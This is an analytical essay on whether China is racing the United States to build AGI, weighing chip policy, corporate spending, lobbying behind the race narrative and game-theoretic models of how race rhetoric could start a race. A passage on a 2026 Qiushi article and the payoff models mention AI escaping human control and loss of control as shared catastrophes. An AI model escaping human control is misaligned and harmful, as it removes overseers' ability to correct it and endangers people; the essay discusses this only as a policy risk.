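China's government has made it harder for its own companies to get better chips. Graylin explains in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. Remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had been sold. Beijing has also pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, although these chips remain behind the best Western ones. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, opposes broad export controls and so has reason to stress such facts. Even so, the policy may be the best single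 piece of evidence that China's leaders did not expect a decisive takeoff soon. It slowed their own laboratories, and a government that thought AGI was two years away would surely have put buying the chips ahead of self-reliance.

American technology companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. In his 2026 testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised in early 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

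But these are mostly private investments. American companies are plainly racing one another without a government crash program, so Chinese companies could be too, even if the Chinese state spends little.

### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies do say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, have made it their goal, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have also expressed that ambition. Alibaba went further in September 2025. Perlo (2025) reported for NBC News, in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, that the company held an event in Hangzhou where a giant screen displayed the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". Its share price rose to historic levels. Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, spoke to NBC for the story, and CSET noted that the story challenged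 the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

Chinese developers have since begun to discuss recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind a fast takeoff, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects statements about it from Chinese laboratories. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Alibaba's slogan is an obvious exception, but Alibaba sells cloud computing, and displaying a slogan is less substantial than trying to make the next model train itself.

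These ambitions would amount to a national race only if the state shared or directed them. Graylin describes companies fighting one another for survival. Zhipu earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on its customers' own computers, and another developer, MiniMax, earns about 70 percent from customers abroad. According to Graylin, the Chinese government knew no more than the American government about what DeepSeek had achieved until the company became famous in January 2025. Graylin adds, however, that the state can still direct these companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake.

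Chinese companies also release models that anyone racing to AGI would presumably keep to themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, all leading Chinese models of 2026, are free for anyone to download, including American labs. These releases and the US government's support for open-weight models are equally hard to reconcile with a belief that building AGI first would bring a decisive advantage.

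### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, made the fullest version of this case in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it. The leaders wanted to use AI to build an economy that no longer depended on cheap exports.

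Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's most useful evidence is how the Chinese government reacted after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched the best Western ones. It put more effort into adoption through the AI+ Initiative. In April 2025 it also passed a law promising private companies stronger protection, which doesn't suggest a plan to merge them into a state laboratory. If Chinese leaders had been holding back only because they thought they couldn't compete, this was the time to start a national project, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in one like the Manhattan Project. They concluded that there was a race to AGI, but that it was between American companies.

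Transformer's article reaches the same conclusion, but its author co-wrote the academic paper behind it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent. The article also quotes several other specialists, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years. He said the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead, and he sees the AI+ Initiative as a continuation of this "very instrumental" approach. China's top economic planning agency has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which did not remain exclusive to their first developers.

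Chan agrees that China's priorities differ from America's and argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. But Chan attributes this partly to "industry constraints", particularly a shortage of computing power and capital. This is the weakest point in the case that China is not racing to AGI, because if Chinese leaders prefer factory robots only for lack of chips, their indifference to AGI could end when Huawei's production improves. Beijing's caution about buying H200s suggests that preference also plays a real part, since it turned down computing power it could have had, but the record does not show how large that part is.

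### Evidence on the other side

Chinese officials treat AI as more than an ordinary industry. In an essay, science minister Yin Hejun called it the largest variable in reshaping national competitiveness and the new focus of competition among great powers. VandeHei believes the American and Chinese governments both expect the country with the most powerful AI to win the coming decades economically and militarily. Di Dongsheng's essay *China's AI Strategy* favors Beijing's practical approach, but its English-language editor wrote in an introduction that Xi's faith in AI to solve China's problems is "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

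The government spends heavily on chips. The third phase of its national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. VandeHei reports that Huawei is still far behind Nvidia despite state help. Catching up would remove the main obstacle to a Chinese crash program, so an American planner can't ignore the effort. But China would want its own chips anyway, because it needs them for cars, phones and weapons, and Washington keeps restricting the foreign supply.

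Travel limits are harder to explain as ordinary industrial policy. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers would reveal confidential information, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. The first fear implies that Beijing regards its researchers' knowledge as a strategic asset, but not necessarily that it is racing to AGI, because governments also guard people who know about jet engines. At the same time, Beijing was letting the researchers' employers publish their models and detailed technical papers.

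The strongest evidence on this side is probably how close Chinese models have come to American ones. Graylin wrote in the spring of 2026 that the gap had once been 12 to 14 months and was now two or three. In September, VandeHei put it at about half a year, citing most of the experts Axios had consulted, but warned that there was no reliable way to measure it. That month, Zhou Li (2026) noted that Kimi K3 had placed fourth among 189 models in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou concluded that the gap was still narrowing, though public tests leave out the models that companies keep to themselves.

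A small gap shows that Chinese companies are capable, but it is little evidence of what the state intends. Gwern's fast follower would also stay a few months behind, at a fraction of the cost, by learning from what the leaders had done. The fast-follower explanation would become much less plausible if Chinese models took a clear lead or Chinese spending rose to American levels.

The size of the gap matters to American planners whether or not China intends to race. Even if progress sped up tenfold, as Aschenbrenner expects, a half-year lead would equal about five years of progress at the earlier pace, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. If Chinese leaders decided to race tomorrow, their companies would start close behind their American rivals.

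### What Beijing has said since July 2026

Much of the case that China is not racing to AGI dates from 2024 and 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. The Chinese government's recent statements still set no AGI goal, but at least one suggests that people close to the leadership are thinking harder about takeoff.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. According to the summary in Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026), AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, and its development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. On the same day, the planning agency and other departments issued an action plan for AI cooperation. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight areas, which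 include data, computing power, talent and ethics. A government secretly racing to AGI could have published all of this too, since it would want to appear cooperative, so these public statements are weaker evidence than the chip approvals.

In September, Chinese officials dismissed American calls to slow AI development, Rao (2026) reported for Semafor in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Around the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. China might refuse to slow down because it is racing to AGI, but it would probably also refuse if it were not, since it wants AI in 90 percent of its economy and suspects that a pause would preserve the American lead. Later that month, VandeHei concluded that China's leaders worried mostly about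 AI being turned against the regime, and not much about rogue AI destroying humanity.

That judgment soon needed revising, because on November 16 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article on AI governance by Qing Yuan (2026). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst".

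The article makes it harder to describe the Party as uninterested in takeoff. Believing in an intelligence explosion could lead a government to race, but only if it also believed that the first country to get there would control the result. Qing Yuan instead describes a danger to everyone that no country can handle alone, and calls for international governance. Four days after the article appeared, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short official record of their meeting adds little detail.

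### What would show that a crash program had begun

The clearest sign that China was racing to AGI would be a central government order making Alibaba, Tencent and other companies hand over a large share of their AI chips for a single effort to train an AGI. No company would willingly give up the chips it uses to serve paying customers, so such an order would show that the state had put AGI ahead of adoption, its current stated priority. The order would also be hard to hide, because thousands of businesses that rent computing power would face shortages or higher prices unless the state had secretly built up a separate stock of chips.

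Other changes would also suggest that China is racing to AGI. Beijing might suddenly approve every Nvidia chip its companies could buy, forbid them to publish their best models, or move leading researchers from rival companies into one institute. Any one of these could have a commercial or security explanation. Alibaba, for instance, is already debating whether free models cost it too much revenue. But if several happened within a few months, along with a budget and a deadline for AGI, they would be hard to explain as industrial policy.

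Another data center, chip fund or speech about leading the world in AI would show that China is competing in AI, but not that it is racing to AGI. Even a Chinese model that beat every American one would not be enough to show that, since it might come from a company that Beijing had hardly noticed, as DeepSeek's breakthrough did.

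## Who has promoted the race story, and why?

People in Washington got the idea that China is racing to build AGI mostly from American technology companies and the people around them, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who disputed the idea in The Wire China. He set out this view in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI, and again in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

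In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He applies the word "fiction" only to the claim that China is already racing the United States to reach that point. Rendall and colleagues quote the chapter's conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

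*When the Chips Are Down* examines what those actors wanted. Yi-Ling Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, traces the race story from 2017 to 2025 through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns. It sets what people said about China beside the policies they were asking for. The article gives examples, but it doesn't count how often companies brought up China or compare them with people who had nothing to gain.

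### One story, several policies

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan, and American companies soon made use of those fears. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had courted the Chinese government in 2016 with a well-publicized jog around Tiananmen Square. In 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors.

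Defense contractors, who wanted government money, gave the same warning. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the private investment figures, though it may be true of a narrower measure such as military budgets. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which had ties to commissioner Jacob Helberg, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

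AGI became central to the race story during the Biden administration. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how Washington's general concern about misuse of AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a fear that China in particular might misuse AI and might reach AGI first. In October 2022 the administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips. After ChatGPT came out a month later, the ideas of a fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage became popular in policy circles and gave officials another reason to keep chips away from China.

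The Trump administration kept describing AI as a race with China but dropped much of the reasoning behind it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology instead of Chinese. By that standard, selling chips to China could help America win. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the consensus for withholding chips as breaking down, partly because American technology companies were seeking profits abroad. Two administrations thus used a race with China to justify nearly opposite chip policies.

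Companies have used the story more consistently in debates about regulation, nearly always to argue for fewer rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI. Witnesses used it to argue for light regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked senators for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

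In 2025 the industry wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The head of a trade group called it "important in the race against China", as Arbel and Tokson report, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The vote is a counterexample to a claim by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who says in the Transformer article that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

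### A sales pitch, a website and a wish list

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the earliest claim in this history that China was pursuing AGI itself. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, he warned American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. This was seven years before the US-China commission asked for an American one. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

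No evidence of such a Chinese project has become public. The official's opinion about Altman's motives does not prove that Altman disbelieved the claim. But Altman was using the claim to ask for a great deal of money, and he was talking to people much better placed than he was to know what China was doing.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website opposing California's SB 1047. The 2024 bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, which Transformer describes as a first for an American regulatory proposal. The site, stopsb1047.com, urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

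Whether that was true depended on how much the tests would delay American companies and how far ahead those companies were, which a slogan leaves out. A few weeks of testing would hardly matter to a company with a year's lead, but could matter to one only a month ahead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Opponents had also argued that it would hurt startups and open-weight models, so it is unclear how much the warning about China contributed to the veto.

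OpenAI made the most systematic use of the argument in early 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the company's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", the date in China's own plan. Google and Anthropic also wrote to the White House about international competition, so OpenAI differed mainly in how much it emphasized the theme.

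OpenAI's requests vary in how much they have to do with China. It asked for faster construction of data centers, and computing power does limit what AI a country can build. It also wanted looser copyright restrictions on training data. American companies could fall behind if Chinese ones trained on books and articles for free, but OpenAI would save money even if China had no AI industry. Its request that the government use more AI has the least to do with China. This would increase the industry's sales, but it is hard to see how it would affect who reaches AGI first.

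### Snyder's theory of exaggerated threats

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to groups that political scientist Jack Snyder studied. Snyder's 1991 book *Myths of Empire* asked why great powers so often expand until they have provoked an overwhelming coalition against themselves. He answered that a few groups, such as armies, arms makers and colonial interests, receive most of the benefits of expansion, while the whole country bears the burden. These groups also know more than the public about foreign affairs and weapons, so they can exaggerate a threat and outsiders have trouble checking their claims.

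Such groups also trade support for each other's programs, so a country may adopt all the programs at once. In Snyder's account of Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonized Russia. Germany ended up with more enemies than any of these groups had wanted.

AI companies fit part of this theory. They know more than Congress about what their models can do and what is coming next. If the government declares a race, they can expect contracts and lighter regulation, while everyone shares the danger of an accident or a war. But the companies' private knowledge is mostly about American AI. The intelligence agencies should know more than the companies about Chinese intentions, and the official who dismissed Altman's claim was apparently not fooled.

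The companies are not a united lobby either. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called such controls "misguided". Both say their policy will help America stay ahead of China. Snyder thought open argument among competing interests helped make democracies less prone to this kind of exaggeration, so the dispute over chips is mildly encouraging.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account may also overstate how much the companies persuaded a government that was already inclined to agree. He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the literature in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* and concluded that the framing is largely driven by state actors and policy commentators, who see AI as important to national security because it has both military and civilian uses. He and Heeks also report critics' view that the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology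 firms and defense contractors. The historian Lawrence Freedman takes a position between the two in the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), arguing that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as real geopolitical need can.

Politicians have also promoted the race story, because a foreign rival can help them argue for or against action by Congress. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Schumer was arguing for more bipartisan work on AI. That May, Republican senator Ted Cruz used the race to argue against European-style regulation.

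### Motive and truth

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to trust their claims less, but it is not evidence about what China is doing. Even if Altman invented the Chinese project in 2017, Beijing could have started a real one the following year.

The same rule applies to people who call the race a myth. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* publicized a Wired investigation, which had reported that a nonprofit called Build American AI was running an influence campaign to promote AI and stoke fear of China. The group has links to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and the Party wants Americans to believe that the Chinese threat is hype. Someone who discounts Andreessen Horowitz's claims because of its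 investments has to discount those of People's Daily too, and judge the race by where China's chips and money are going.

Western critics have commitments too. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on the risks of advanced AI, and people in that field generally want the two countries to cooperate. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Under its old name, it also funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that Transformer lists among those that appear to have shaped Biden's policy on China. Transformer discloses this and, to its credit, includes its funder's grantees in the story.

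Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, have praised China in opinion pieces for applying AI throughout society. In response, researchers at CSET agreed that American companies' focus on large language models is a distraction from practical applications, but argued that China "has by no means de-emphasized" AGI. Schmidt's record is hard to square with the view that self-interest alone explains the race story. In 2021 he chaired a national commission that called China's progress in AI a concern for all Americans and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, but he later criticized his own country's preoccupation with AGI.

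Transformer accepts that some promoters of the story are sincere, as do Rendall and colleagues. Biden's senior officials probably were. Axios reported in January 2025, as they were leaving office, that every background conversation with them about AI came back to China. By then they no longer needed to win support for new policies, though they still had reason to defend their record.

Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. By the spring of 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. Aschenbrenner profits if people accept the essay's argument, which is a reason for suspicion, but someone who sincerely believed the argument would make the same investments. The fund would also do well if American companies kept building data centers to compete with one another, so it is weak evidence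 of what Aschenbrenner thinks about China.

Anthropic's support for export controls is better evidence of sincere belief in the race story, but it is not decisive. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the story to ask for more government intervention in the industry, which he would be unlikely to do if it were only an excuse for deregulation. The controls cost billions of dollars in chip sales, but most of those sales are Nvidia's. Anthropic sells no chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. It would be much stronger evidence of conviction if a company gave up a large part of its own revenue because it feared China.

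Zuckerberg's case comes closest to a test of one person's motives, because his public attitude to China changed along with his company's needs. But he may have changed his mind because Chinese technology companies had become more formidable by 2018 and Facebook was still blocked in China. The public record can show what people asked for when they warned about China and who stood to gain, but it mostly can't show what they privately believed.

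Snyder noticed that leaders who grow up hearing about an exaggerated threat may believe it, even if the people who first spread it knew better. According to Transformer, something similar has happened with AI, and many of the most influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley now treat the race as a fact. If so, Altman's motives in 2017 matter less than they once did, because an official who believes that China is racing will act on that belief regardless of who first spread it.

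## How could declaring a race turn an indifferent rival into a racer?

Americans who talk about an AI race are mostly addressing Washington, but officials in Beijing can also read their public reports. Werner (2024) built an argument around these Chinese readers in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for Palladium magazine.

As early as 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly described real changes, because companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But the rhetoric can do damage before anyone races, for example if a legislature drops a safety rule for fear of falling behind. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) likewise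 argues that the race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Those papers were about AI in general, but Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed AGI in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), which included the bullet point "Beliefs matter". At the time, AI consisted of many competitions with changing leaders, and AGI was speculative. He suggested that if AGI came to seem imminent, people might decide there was no room for many winners, and a different kind of race could begin.

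### The argument in six premises

Werner's essay does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. China could compete for AGI but has not made reaching it first a national goal.
2. Influential Americans say in public that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible advantage, and that it must be the United States.
3. Chinese leaders hear this and believe enough of it to fear permanent subjugation.
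4. A government with that fear will try to catch up or, if it thinks it can't, will try to stop the leader.
5. Without the American talk, Chinese leaders would not have come to that fear, or would have come to it much later.
6. Americans take the Chinese response as proof of a race and speed up, which gives Beijing more reason to do the same.

The argument needs the fifth premise, which Werner leaves unstated, that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Biggs set this condition for any self-fulfilling prophecy. Werner phrases the third premise as an "if". Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China might feel compelled to race if the narrative took hold, citing Werner's essay. So the argument is still mostly reasoning about how leaders might respond.

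Werner believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, but argues that race talk is a bad way to stay ahead. Werner thinks American companies could reasonably raise the alarm only if China were going all out while Washington lagged. In August 2024, however, Werner judged China to be about a year behind.

The third premise covers three ways of changing a government's mind. Chinese leaders might raise their estimate of what AGI can do (the prize channel). They might conclude that Washington means to dominate them (the threat channel). Or they might keep their opinions on both matters while Chinese officials and companies that already want a race gain influence (the domestic channel).

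### The prize channel

To illustrate the prize channel with invented numbers, suppose Chinese leaders think fast takeoff has a 5% chance of happening and would start a crash program if they put the chance at 10%. An American commission then calls for a U.S. crash program. How much the Chinese leaders should change their estimate depends on how much more likely the commission would be to make that call if fast takeoff were coming than if it weren't.

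Suppose the call would be three times as likely. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and the new evidence raises them to 3 to 19, or about 14%, so Beijing mobilizes. If the call would be only twice as likely, the odds rise to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%, and Beijing does nothing. Whether a race starts then depends on whether Beijing settles on two times or three, and no Chinese analyst could judge American motives that precisely.

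The rival's initial belief matters at least as much. To join the race, leaders who gave fast takeoff a 1% chance would need evidence eleven times likelier if it were true than if it were false, and hardly any speech is that informative. Leaders already at 8% would need a ratio of only about 1.3. Race talk is therefore most dangerous when the rival is wavering, and nearly harmless when the rival thinks AGI is a fantasy.

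Repetition should count for less than it seems to. If a source is twice as likely to predict fast takeoff when it is coming as when it isn't, hearing from that source should raise an estimate of 5% to about 9.5%. A second, independent source of the same quality should raise it to about 17%, but one that only repeats the first should leave it at 9.5%. Much American race talk goes back to a few companies and essays, so a careful analyst in Beijing would discount most of it as repetition, but a busy minister who hears the same claim from a commission, a senator and three chief executives may treat each as separate evidence.

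Unlike an endorsement, an argument can also persuade a rival who distrusts its source. The US-China commission gave no reasons for thinking that takeoff would be fast, so its report could influence Beijing only through the commission's authority. Aschenbrenner's essay gives reasons, and a Chinese engineer can check them without trusting the author. Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund, but that doesn't matter if the trends in computing power hold up.

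American talk could also lower the threshold at which Beijing acts. A threshold of 10% makes sense if being left behind without a crash program would be ten times as bad as running one. If Chinese leaders became convinced that it would be twenty times as bad, the threshold would drop to 5%, where their estimate already stands. They would mobilize without having learned anything about the technology. Dario Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" could have this effect on the leaders of a Communist state. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites that phrase as a clear reason for China and Russia to fear for their security.

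### The threat channel

The spiral model, which the political scientist Robert Jervis developed in the 1970s, is the standard account of how defensive steps start a contest. Each government knows that its own weapons are for defense and assumes that everyone else knows it too, so when a rival arms in response, it concludes that the rival is aggressive and arms further. The rival reasons in the same way. Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which the other side really is aggressive and any sign of weakness encourages it. A loud declaration of resolve makes a spiral worse but may help against an aggressor, and the government making it often can't tell which situation it faces.

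*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), draws on a 1978 article by Jervis about the security dilemma. It notes that countries are especially likely to alarm one another when outsiders can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI is close to the worst case, since a data center looks the same whatever it trains. Race rhetoric therefore influences how a rival interprets what it sees. A Chinese analyst looking at a huge American data center might assume it is for chatbots, but might suspect a military purpose after reading a call for a new Manhattan Project.

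Chinese analysts had little reason to interpret US intentions charitably even before the recent calls for a crash program. A Hoover Institution essay, written soon after MIT announced partnerships with two Chinese AI companies, described a severe US-China security dilemma made worse by mistrust and misperception.

Katzke and Futerman model the decision as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their view, racing to superintelligence carries such a high risk of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home that a state confident of its rival's restraint would hold back too.

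The payoff table they print does not fit this description. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it gives a state 2 points for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and no trust would be needed. But Katzke and Futerman write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well. The two numbers therefore appear to be reversed. Swapping them gives the following payoffs for one of the two states, and the other state's are the same:

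| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which means *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

This threshold is low. If a speech cut Beijing's confidence in American restraint from 70% to 40%, Beijing would still hold back. But the payoffs are only examples, and the result depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone, which the table puts just one point below mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's total mercy as a worst case, which would justify a much lower payoff. If it were −7 instead of 0, a state would need even odds that its rival would hold back,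 and the same drop from 70% to 40% would start a race.

The prize and threat channels therefore reinforce each other. A rival that expects little from superintelligence can tolerate a lot of American bluster. Once it believes that coming second would mean subjugation, it needs much more confidence in American restraint to stay out of the race, but American speakers are giving it less reason for that confidence.

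The model is hard to apply to China, however, because Katzke and Futerman assume that both states already understand what superintelligence could do. An indifferent rival either doesn't understand this or doesn't believe it, so the model doesn't describe it yet. It would have to raise its estimate of what superintelligence is worth, at least a little, before American intentions to build it could frighten it.

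A declaration might also restrict the country that makes it. Katzke and Futerman mention a public promise to cooperate as a commitment, though a weak one, because breaking it damages the speaker's credibility. A public promise to race could bind the speaker in the same way. A president who has told voters that second place means subjugation can't easily accept a pause, and a rival that understands this will be less hopeful about getting one.

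### When racing is already the best move

Many supporters of racing see a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If they are right, Beijing's opinion of American intentions is irrelevant, because it would race to win if the United States held back and to avoid losing if it didn't. Talk would change nothing, since a government that understood its situation would already be racing.

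Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, defends roughly this view. A state can build nuclear weapons and never use them, and fear of retaliation keeps the peace. But Ash argues that building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeded.

Abraham and colleagues work out when the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives *B*. A country at the baseline pace still has some chance *x*, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for shared catastrophes such as an uncontrolled AGI.

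If both countries stay at the baseline pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than *c*, the race is a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

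Race talk can therefore matter a great deal before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because it can change which game the two countries think they are in. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 80 points more than the second, a country at the baseline pace has a 40% chance of winning against one that accelerates, and the shared cost is 20 points. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, which is worth 0.1 × 80, or 8 points, before the shared cost. Under the model's payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 8/20, or 40%.

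Suppose speeches persuade both governments that the difference between first and second place is twice as large. Each now needs to be 80% sure that the other will hold back. If they think the difference is three times as large, the gain from accelerating is 24, which exceeds the shared loss, and no amount of trust is enough. They are now in a prisoner's dilemma, though the technology has not changed.

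Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can have a similar effect. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. The baseline pace might earn more, as it would for China if spreading AI through factories and hospitals paid better than diverting chips to an AGI project. Suppose that the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost by 10 points, but that the baseline pace earns 1 extra point in each year that AGI doesn't arrive. A country whose rival is holding back should then hold back too if it thinks the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below about 9%. A confident American forecast of AGI by 2027 could raise China's estimate above that threshold, even if China's view of the prize stayed the same.

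Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same beliefs about the prize and the danger, but an indifferent rival sees less promise in AGI than the Americans do. In their model, the shared danger is also the only downside of accelerating, whereas a real crash program would take chips and money away from other uses. A rival that thought the prize was small would have good reason not to start one, even if it knew that the Americans were racing. Beliefs may therefore matter more than they do in the model.

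Talk about the danger should make a rival less inclined to race, unlike talk about the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, shows that even a small chance of losing control of superintelligence may be enough. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, likewise finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

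In a passage quoted in the same post, Aschenbrenner argues that governments convinced enough by AGI to take the safety risk seriously would also realize that falling months behind could be permanent. That seems right about governments that think the matter through. But American race talk stresses the prize more than the danger. The commission's recommendation and most of the lobbying left out the danger.

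### The domestic channel

China's leaders choose among proposals from ministries, companies, the military and scientific advisers, who all want money. The first two channels leave this out by treating China as a single decision-maker. Some of these groups already favor a push for AGI, and they can quote an American declaration to support their case even if they don't believe it.

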